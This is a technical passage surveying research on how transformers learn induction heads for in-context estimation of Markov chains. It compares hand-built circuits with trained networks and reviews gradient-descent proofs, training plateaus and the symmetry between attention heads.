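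Looking back three tokens is therefore 60% as useful as looking back one while the network still does both poorly. In a chain that usually switches, tokens three steps apart usually differ too, so the longer distance carries some of the same information. Edelman and colleagues treat the other odd distances as a spurious by-product because the optimal solution doesn't use them. These distances are unnecessary at the end of training, since the counts of direct transitions already contain all the sequence's information about the chain. Earlier in training, they give the first layer a useful but weaker signal.

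In the trained models, the bias was temporary. With two tokens, it was visible after 64,000 training sequences, but by the end of training the first layer attended to the previous token, as in the construction. A network whose training stopped early could still have some of the bias. Its attention would then look like a blurred previous-token head, with extra weight at distance 3 that a random leak would not produce.

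### Several heads for several parents

For higher orders, the best evidence about weights again comes from Nichani and colleagues. Each of their trained first-layer heads attended to one parent on order-2 chains, on order-3 chains and in the example where one parent is about halfway back to the start of the sequence.

The task alone doesn't require this division of labour. Suppose the parents' one-hot tokens are a and b, and two heads produce the mixtures 0.7a + 0.3b and 0.3a + 0.7b. Subtracting 0.3 times the second mixture from 0.7 times the first leaves 0.4a, and the reverse leaves 0.4b. A later layer could include these subtractions in its weights and match the parents just as well. Training produced the construction's cleaner arrangement even though the architecture permits many others.

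If all heads in a layer start with identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. Nichani and colleagues therefore replaced the zero initial weights with small random ones. Chance then determines which head attends to which parent, so a comparison with the construction has to allow for the heads being in a different order.

The match covers only part of the circuit. The trained networks had k heads in each layer, not just in layer 1, but the published plots for several parents show only layer 1. The extra heads in layer 2 might all perform the same match, or each might check some of the parents, and the layer 1 weights can't show which.

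The order-2 experiment of Edelman and colleagues leaves open a similar question of how the trained network divides the computation among its heads. The network had three heads per layer, more than the construction needs. Its loss on sequences of 200 tokens came close to the Bayes-optimal loss, which shows that it used both preceding tokens.

### Can a single head learn more than order 1?

Edelman and colleagues also tried one head per layer on the order-2 task, and reported in a single sentence that these models did no better than bigram statistics. Rajaraman and colleagues, however, found that two-layer transformers with one head per layer learned chains up to order 4, and that three-layer ones learned order-8 chains, the highest order they tested.

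Their evidence is the gap between the model's test loss and the optimal loss, averaged over three runs for each order. This gap is a sensitive test of which tokens a network uses for these chains, because the rows of the transition matrix are independent. A predictor that ignores the oldest relevant token has to average two unrelated distributions, which raises the loss from 0.5 to about 0.6 nats with a two-token vocabulary and equally common contexts. A two-layer network close to the optimum at order 4 must therefore be using all four tokens, but the loss doesn't show how the network stores and compares them.

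Rajaraman and colleagues emphasise that they trained for sufficiently long, up to 25,000 steps. But they also used an architecture based on GPT-2, which includes MLPs and layer normalisation, whereas the models of Edelman and colleagues contained only attention layers. Because the two studies differed in both training and architecture, their results alone can't show which was responsible for the different outcomes.

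The sharper lower bound derived earlier implies that an attention-only network whose single first-layer head attends by position alone can't form an order-2 induction head, however long it trains. Packed contexts remove this limit in networks with MLPs and layer normalisation.

The sharper bound excludes a head that always ranks full matches first, but it does not exclude every improvement on bigram statistics. A simple case suggests why improvement is difficult. Suppose the only first-layer head stores mostly the previous token and a little of the one before it, and the matching head compares this mixture with the current token, B. Positions preceded by B B then score slightly higher than positions preceded by A B. This helps if the sequence ends in B B, but it favours the wrong positions if the sequence ends in A B. Including older tokens in the query might yield a small net gain, but no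 choice of weights gets both cases right.

The two reports are therefore compatible. Edelman and colleagues observed a limit of small attention-only models, and Rajaraman and colleagues showed that it doesn't extend to standard transformers. Training both architectures on the same order-2 data for the same number of steps would test this explanation. If the attention-only model eventually beat bigram statistics by a wide margin, that would mean either that its first layer uses the tokens to direct its attention or that its second layer computes the estimate without an order-2 induction head.

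### Do single-head models pack the context?

If a single head carries several tokens by packing them, its attention should show a recognisable pattern. *What One Cannot, Two Can* looked for this pattern in two-layer, single-head transformers trained on Markov chains of orders 1 to 3 with a two-token vocabulary. The models were trained for 30,000 steps on sequences of up to 64 positions.

At order 3, the average attention in layer 1 rises from the previous token to the token three steps back, then drops to zero. The construction has the same shape, with weights of 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13, or about 0.08, 0.23 and 0.69. The layer 2 attention closely resembles that of an ideal order-3 induction head. The paper shows this attention for three sequences at each order, next to the ideal pattern and the difference between the two.

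The rising pattern rules out a head that weights the three tokens equally, which would lose their order, and one that attends only to the previous token, which would lose the other two. But rising weights aren't enough for packing to work. With weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, a context with A three steps back and B in the other two places gives A and B half the weight each, and so does the context with A and B swapped. The ratios must keep every context distinct, so the measured values matter as well as the rising pattern.

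Packing in general also does not require the oldest token to have the most weight. As shown earlier, a circuit that gives the newest token the most weight can work without the MLP. The fact that the trained network gives the oldest token the most weight is therefore a clue about the rest of the circuit.

At the last position T, the first layer stores the tokens at T − 1, T − 2 and T − 3, with the most weight on T − 3. The context to be matched consists of the tokens at T, T − 1 and T − 2, so the query has to ignore the token at T − 3 and depend most strongly on the one at T − 2, which corresponds to the most heavily weighted token in the keys. A query that is a linear function of the current token and the stored vector can't do both, because replacing the token at T − 3 moves the query in the same direction as the same replacement at T − 2, but further.

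If the second layer's attention is close to ideal for all contexts, some nonlinear step must prepare the query. The obvious candidate is the MLP between the attention layers, which the construction uses to remove the oldest token. This is indirect evidence for the published circuit, and it assumes that the average first-layer pattern is typical of individual sequences.

The experiments in *What One Cannot, Two Can* examine attention maps and do not test what the trained MLP computes, so they don't show that it isolates the oldest token and subtracts it, as the construction describes. With two possible tokens, the last four positions have only 16 combinations, and an MLP could instead learn a suitable query for each one separately. The paper's analysis of gradient descent doesn't show which method the MLP learns either, because it covers order 1 and assumes that the MLP already gives the correct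 output.

A direct test would change only the token at T − 3 and compare the second layer's scores for positions well before the end of the sequence. If the MLP removes that token from the query, the scores should stay the same. To distinguish subtraction from a lookup table, one could train on a larger vocabulary, leave some four-token combinations out of the training data, and then test the network on them. The scores should still be correct if the network learned to subtract, because only a lookup table would need an entry for each combination.

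Second-layer errors could provide another test. The published packed circuit is least sensitive to the newest token. If the contexts A A A and A A B, written with the newest token last, have occurred equally often, limiting the wrong one to 1% of the attention requires a κ of about 1,300. A trained network that used this circuit with smaller scores would confuse these two contexts but still separate A A A from B A A, which differs in the oldest token. The k-head circuit with equal matching strengths would confuse both pairs to the same degree.

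## Whether gradient descent provably reaches the construction

Training can produce weights like the hand-written ones, but successful runs don't prove that it must. A proof has to track several weight matrices whose gradients depend on one another, so each theorem below simplifies the problem by fixing part of the network, training the layers in stages, or starting close to the answer. Most cover only order 1, but *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) also covers higher orders.

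| Theorem | What training changes | What stays fixed | Data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | layer 1's position matrix, then layer 2's token matrix | readout and all other blocks | order-1 chains and one-parent graphs | near-optimal loss for large T |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | one bias per distance, then β | everything else, including a correct MLP | order-1 chains | near-optimal loss for large T |
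| Edelman and colleagues | both layers of a linear model, two steps | readout; no softmax | two-token chains, harder ones in step 2 | order-1 counting |
| Bietti and colleagues | readout, matching, previous-token matrix, one step each | random embeddings and value matrices | one successor per trigger token | induction head (informal statement) |
| Muşat and colleagues | three numbers at once | the other 16, at zero | N item–label pairs, orthonormal vectors | circuit forms in time of order N² |
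| Wang and colleagues | layer 1, then layer 2, six numbers in all | the other matrix entries | Gaussian numbers as tokens | a plateau, then loss goes to zero |
| Chen and colleagues | choice of tokens, then copying heads, then β | form of the matching score | order-k chains that mix fast enough | matching on the most informative tokens |

Nearly all of these results assume that training follows the gradient of the expected loss, so they don't account for the noise from training on a finite number of sequences.

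### Why the true parent grows fastest

The proof by Nichani and colleagues gives the clearest account of how a previous-token head can form. They fix the readout and keep only the three blocks that are large after training. Layer 1's position matrix starts at zero, and layer 2's token matrix starts at $\beta_0 I$, with a small positive $\beta_0$. They first train layer 1 with layer 2 frozen, then train layer 2 with layer 1 frozen.

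Let $a_{ij}$ be layer 1's attention from position i to position j. After layer 1, the vector at position i contains the current token $t_T$ with weight $z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\mathbb{1}[t_j = t_T]$. Because $\beta_0$ is small, layer 2 attends almost evenly, and position i receives about

$$\frac{1}{T}\big(1 + \beta_0 (z_i - \bar z)\big),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the $z_i$. Raising $a_{ij}$ therefore moves a little attention to position i whenever $t_j$ equals the current token. This lowers the loss if $t_i$ is then a likely next token. Averaged over sequences, the loss falls at a rate of $\frac{\beta_0}{ST}\,g_{ij}$ per unit of $a_{ij}$, with

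$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu(s')}\,\Pr(t_j = s,\ t_i = s')\right] - 1.$$

Here π is the transition matrix and μ is its long-run token distribution. The formula for $g_{ij}$ has an error of order $T^{-1/2}$ for Markov chains, because the token frequencies in a finite sequence differ slightly from μ.

If j is the parent of i, the joint probability is $\mu(s)\pi(s'\mid s)$, and $g_{ij}$ equals the χ² mutual information between the two tokens. This is a measure of dependence, the sum over all pairs of tokens of

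$$\frac{\big(\Pr(s,s')-\Pr(s)\Pr(s')\big)^2}{\Pr(s)\Pr(s')},$$

and it is zero for independent tokens. For any other earlier position j, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that $g_{ij}$ is at most the average of two mutual informations, one between $t_i$ and its parent and one between $t_i$ and $t_j$. The data-processing inequality says that information can't increase along a chain of dependence. Since $t_j$ is related to $t_i$ only through the parent, its mutual information with $t_i$ is lower, and so $g_{ij}$ is largest at the parent.

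For the two-token chain from the previous section, $g_{ij}$ is 1/3 at distance 1, zero at distance 2 and 1/5 at distance 3, the same values that explained the bias towards odd distances.

The softmax explains why the bias is temporary in this model. The score behind $a_{ij}$ changes at a rate proportional to

$$a_{ij}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_l a_{il}\,g_{il}\Big),$$

so a score rises only while its $g$ exceeds the attention-weighted average. At first the average is low, and the scores for distances 1, 3 and 5 all rise. By the time distance 1 has 60% of the attention, the average is at least 1/5 and the score for distance 3 can no longer rise.

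The data-processing inequality doesn't cover attention from a position to itself, because a token is more informative about itself than its parent is. This case relies on the theorem's requirement that every transition probability average 1/S over the prior. At j = i, the formula reduces to the expected sum of the probabilities $\pi(s\mid s)$ minus 1, which is zero under that requirement. Without it, gradient descent could initially move layer 1 in the wrong direction. In the two-token example, if the probability of repeating a token is uniform between 1/2 and 1, $g$ is 1/2 at distance 0 and 1/3 at distance 1. A strict causal mask would remove the problem because it prevents positions from attending to themselves.

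Layer 1 continues to sharpen until each position with a parent puts all but O(1/T) of its attention on that parent. Positions without a parent have $g_{ij}$ close to zero for every j, so they continue to attend evenly.

In the second stage, the symmetry between tokens leaves only the matching strength β to learn. Its gradient is again a kind of mutual information, which stays positive until β is of order log T. Layer 1's leak multiplied by β is then of order (log T)/T, so the two layers satisfy the condition that the basic construction places on its two limits. The final loss exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times

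$$\frac{\log T}{T^{c\gamma}},$$

where c is a constant and γ/S is the smallest transition probability the prior allows. For graphs in which one position has several children, a shorter effective length replaces T in the denominator.

A second theorem extends the result to chains unlike those in training. The trained network estimates any chain whose transition probabilities are all at least γ/S, with an error of the same form, as one would expect of a circuit that counts. The usual Dirichlet prior doesn't quite meet the conditions of either theorem, since it can produce transition probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Nichani and colleagues note that, for a suitable constant γ, the prior meets the training conditions with probability 0.99.

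Theorem 4 of *What One Cannot, Two Can* adapts this argument to a transformer with relative positions. Layer 1 has one trainable number per distance, shared by all positions, and layer 2 has a single number that multiplies the matching score. The theorem assumes that the MLP already produces the right query. At order 1 this assumption is not restrictive, because the query is the current token, which a skip connection supplies. The training procedure leaves out layer normalisation while layer 1 trains and restores it for layer 2. The rate of convergence is the same, but the theorem doesn't cover whether training finds the packed context or the MLP that unpacks it.

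### Which part forms first

Nichani and colleagues train the previous-token head before the matching head. Muşat and colleagues prove that when the parts train together, they form in the opposite order, with the readout first, then the matching, and last the attention to the previous token.

The two results are compatible because their starting points differ. Nichani and colleagues fix the readout and start layer 2 with a weak comparison of the right form, and these are the two parts that have to form first in the other model. The rate at which layer 1 learns contains the factor $\beta_0$, the initial strength of that comparison. If layer 2 started at zero, all its scores would be equal whatever layer 1 copied, so layer 1 would have no gradient. A readout of zero would remove the gradient from both attention layers. Nichani and colleagues' choice of training schedule determines the order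 in which their layers learn.

In the model of Muşat and colleagues, all three numbers start at zero and follow gradient flow on a squared loss. The context has N item–label pairs, and the query is the last item. A number counts as emerged when it first reaches 1/2.

The readout is learned first because untrained attention averages all 2N + 1 vectors in the sequence, including the correct label. The gradient on the readout is therefore of order 1/N, and the readout emerges after a time of order N. The loss hardly changes, however. With orthonormal vectors, the best multiple of that average reduces the squared error by a fraction of only 1/(2N + 3), or about 1% for 50 pairs.

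The matching signal is much weaker. Layer 1 still averages everything, so the item makes up only about 1/(2N) of what the label's position stores. That position also receives about 1/(2N) of layer 2's attention. The gradient is the product of these two factors, so it is of order 1/N², and matching takes a time of order N² to emerge. Layer 1 then has a strong gradient and soon attends from each label to its item. The complete circuit therefore also forms in a time of order N², so doubling the number of pairs makes training take about four times as long.

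This theorem allows only three numbers to change. The restriction is partly supported by the earlier result that 19 numbers describe the full simplified network throughout training. To prove that result, Muşat and colleagues apply the same rotation E to all the item and label vectors. This leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the expected gradient must stay the same too. But the rotation also turns a block G of the gradient into $EGE^\top$, so G must equal $EGE^\top$ for every rotation, which is true only of multiples of the identity. For position vectors, the matrix that swaps their two halves is also allowed, because the labels' positions are built with it. Counting the allowed terms gives 3 numbers in layer 1, 12 in layer 2 and 4 in the readout. Experiments show that three of these numbers are enough, but this hasn't been proved, so the N² law is proved only for the three-number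 model.

Bietti and colleagues find the same top-down order of learning with random embeddings. In their task, when a trigger token reappears, its fixed successor is already in the context, while other tokens are no more common than usual. The average of the context therefore correlates with the answer, and one gradient step on the readout is enough to learn this correlation. One step on the matching matrix and then one on the previous-token matrix complete the circuit. The informal theorem assumes unlimited data and high dimension.

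It also prescribes the order of the steps, so the evidence that training tends to follow this order comes from their experiments. They froze different matrices for the first 300 steps and found that the attention matrices learned nothing until the readout had formed. The matching matrix also learned more easily with the previous-token matrix frozen than the previous-token matrix did with the matching matrix frozen. The previous-token matrix learned the first 64 positions much faster than later ones. They attribute this to the task, which only requires finding the first occurrence of each trigger, usually early in the sequence. For a Markov chain, this shortcut would waste most of the data, because the estimator has to count every occurrence.

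### Two steps in a linear model

Edelman and colleagues show how layer 1 changes when layer 2 starts without comparing tokens. Their model has no softmax, only a token matrix W for layer 2 and one weight $v_d$ for each distance d in layer 1. All entries of W start equal, and so do all the $v_d$.

After one gradient step on two-token chains, the diagonal entries of W have grown about four times as much as the others, so layer 2 begins to compare tokens. The weights in layer 1 have learned nothing useful. For sequences of t tokens, the increase in $v_d$ is proportional to

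$$\frac{(t-d)(t-d+1)}{2},$$

plus lower-order terms. This is just the number of query–key pairs in which the key has a token d steps before it. It is largest at distance 0, whatever the chain. Only in the second step, when W favours equal tokens, does the weight at distance 1 become the largest.

Under their convergence result, which they state informally in the main text, two gradient descent steps on the margin loss mentioned earlier are enough to reach the order-1 counting solution. This requires suitable learning rates, weight decay in layer 2 and a curriculum in which the second step uses only harder chains, which carry the most information about the solution. One step per layer can therefore suffice under favourable conditions, but the result doesn't cover ordinary training on a fixed distribution.

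### Plateaus

When Edelman and colleagues trained ordinary attention-only transformers, the loss fell in stages. The models first predicted all tokens with equal probability, then used single-token frequencies in the context, and only after a long plateau used transition frequencies. During the plateau, their predictions were much closer to the single-token solution than to the order-1 solution.

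If there are two tokens, both switching probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1, and the context is long, predicting equal probabilities gives a loss of 0.69 nats per token. Using single-token frequencies lowers the loss to 0.56, and using the true transition probabilities lowers it to 0.48. The simpler solution of counting single tokens therefore achieves about 60% of the possible improvement without requiring the layers to work together.

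Edelman and colleagues tested whether this intermediate solution helps or hinders learning by training models on chains whose single-token frequencies carried no information. For example, if a two-token chain switches with the same probability from either token, both tokens are equally common in the long run. Models trained on such chains learned much faster, even when tested on the original distribution. The single-token solution therefore seems to be unnecessary and to slow learning.

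The linear model suggests a reason. Its first gradient step favours distance 0 while W is still nearly constant, and a model with such weights counts single tokens. The strong preference for distance 0 disappears on chains without single-token information. However, the linear model spends little or no time at the single-token solution, so it can't explain how long the plateau lasts in a transformer.

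Wang and colleagues calculate a plateau's length in a different model. The network has to produce two outputs: the token two steps before the last one, which it can find by position alone, and the output of an order-1 matching head. They first train layer 1 until it copies the previous token perfectly. In layer 2, the positional output then loses 99% of its error in a time that doesn't grow with the sequence, while the matching output still has at least 99% of its own. The matching output stays on a plateau for a time proportional to

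$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\,L\,\ln(1/\sigma)}{w^2}.$$

L is the sequence length, σ is the initial size of the weights, w sets the strength of the target's matching, and α is the weight of the positional output relative to the matching output.

The factor ln(1/σ) arises because the matching score contains the product of a query weight and a key weight. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both grow exponentially from σ, and they are too small to affect the output for most of this growth period. Starting at σ = 0.0001 instead of 0.01 doubles the length of the plateau. Nichani and colleagues merge the query and key matrices into one, which removes this source of delay.

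The linear growth in L is compatible with the N² law of Muşat and colleagues. Here layer 1 is already complete when timing starts, and the factor L appears because the matching part of the target shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

### Why lower-order solutions hold training up

For higher-order n-grams, there is a plateau at each lower-order estimator. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) prove in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* that the gradient nearly vanishes at these estimators. Their model is the k-head circuit in disentangled form, with layer-1 attention that depends only on position. They represent a lower-order estimator by setting the outputs of the heads for older tokens to zero and having layer 2 ignore those heads' slots.

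When a network computes the order-1 estimator on an order-2 task, the gradient of the loss is zero in the limit of long sequences and large scores. The gradient is the average of the network's error, meaning its predicted distribution minus the true one, multiplied by the sensitivity of its log-prediction to the weights. The error depends on both preceding tokens, but in this limit the sensitivity depends only on the last token and the transition matrix. One can therefore average the error over the older token first, holding the matrix and last token fixed. This averaging turns the true distribution into the order-1 distribution, which is what the network predicts, so the errors cancel.

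The network could improve only by making two changes together. A head must copy the older token, and layer 2 must compare it with the right token in the query. Neither change helps alone, because layer 2 either would not use the copied token or would find an empty slot where that token should be.

For finite T and a score multiplier c, the bound on the gradient has two terms:

$$\sqrt{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,O\big(\|p-\hat p\|^2\big) + O\big(T\sqrt{c}\,e^{-c}\big),$$

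where $\hat p$ is the lower-order estimate and p is the distribution it estimates. Varre and colleagues state that the first term decays exponentially in T, but the mean squared error of an observed frequency falls only like 1/T. Their conclusion survives the correction. With c proportional to T, as they choose, the first term is of order $T^{-1/2}$ and the second is far smaller.

The theorem describes points in weight space. It doesn't prove that training comes near them, nor does it establish how long training stays there or how it leaves. Varre and colleagues list the escape from these points as an open problem. Their experiment shows one path that training can take. They trained a network with two heads in layer 1 on order-2 Markov chains, with a vocabulary of five tokens and sequences of length 32. Both heads first attended evenly to all earlier positions. On the next plateau, both attended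 to the previous token. Then one head moved to the token two steps back, and the loss fell again.

### Symmetry between heads

The plateau with two identical heads shows why proofs for k > 1 are difficult. Random initial weights make the heads differ slightly, but a proof must still show that these differences grow until each head attends to a different parent. With one parent per position, a single ranking of the $g_{ij}$ determines which token the head learns to attend to, but with several parents, the best token for one head depends on what the others already copy. Nichani and colleagues identify the symmetry between heads as the obstacle and leave the case of several parents to future work.

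Chen and colleagues get past the obstacle by assigning the heads in advance. They use one head for each distance in a window, and head h starts with a position bias that favours distance h. They describe this as "slightly breaking the symmetry", but their condition is demanding. With H heads, each must start with at least

$$\left(1+\frac{r}{14}\right)^{-1/(2H)}$$

of its attention on its assigned token. Here r is the relative gap in information between the best set of tokens and the runner-up, which is at most 1. For three heads, the required share is 98.9% in the most favourable case and higher for smaller gaps. The copying heads are therefore almost complete before training starts. Chen and colleagues also report experiments in which all the weights train together, with similar results.

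What training has to discover in their theorem is which of the copied tokens to use. An MLP-like layer has one trainable coefficient for every set of up to D heads. The matching score for a set is a product, so it is 1 if all the tokens in the set agree and 0 if any differ, whereas the k-head circuit adds up the agreements. Gradient flow first trains these coefficients, then sharpens the heads and finally raises the matching strength. In the limit, the network counts the tokens that followed earlier matches on the set R that maximises

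$$\tilde I(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_m \frac{\mu(m\mid z_R)^2}{\mu(m)} - 1\right)\mu(z_R)\right],$$

where $z_R$ is the combination of tokens at the distances in R. The first factor measures how much the combination reveals about the next token m. The second is its frequency, which appears because layer 2 still attends almost evenly when the set is chosen. A combination that rarely matches can then hardly change the output.

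The winning set need not contain all the parents. Suppose the rows of the transition matrix are independent and all contexts are equally common. Leaving out one of several parents averages S rows together, which divides the information by S but makes each combination S times as frequent. These effects cancel, so in this approximation every non-empty set of parents scores the same, and only differences in how common the contexts are can make one set score higher. The criterion also doesn't depend on sequence length, even though matching all the parents is always better with enough data. Chen and colleagues identify conditions under which the criterion selects the full set. Outside those conditions, they prove only convergence to a useful estimator, possibly of lower order than the chain.

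A single-head network has no symmetry between heads to break, but it has to learn the packing weights and the MLP. *What One Cannot, Two Can* includes an appendix with a perturbative analysis of its version with two first-layer heads, but leaves the full learning dynamics at higher orders to future work.

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies higher orders using a simpler source, in which each token depends on just one of the m tokens before it, chosen at random. The probabilities of that choice change from sequence to sequence, but the transition matrix is always the same, so the network can store the matrix in its weights. For three tokens and m = 4, such a source has 9 free parameters, compared with 162 for a general order-4 chain. D'Angelo and Flammarion construct a three-layer transformer with one head per layer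 that estimates the probabilities of the choice from the context. It uses one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method that here multiplies each probability by a factor and rescales them to sum to 1. Transformers trained from scratch with the Adam optimiser closely matched the construction in their predictions, attention patterns and learned transition matrix. The theorems cover what the circuit computes and how close its estimate is to the Bayes-optimal one, but the evidence that gradient descent finds the circuit is experimental.
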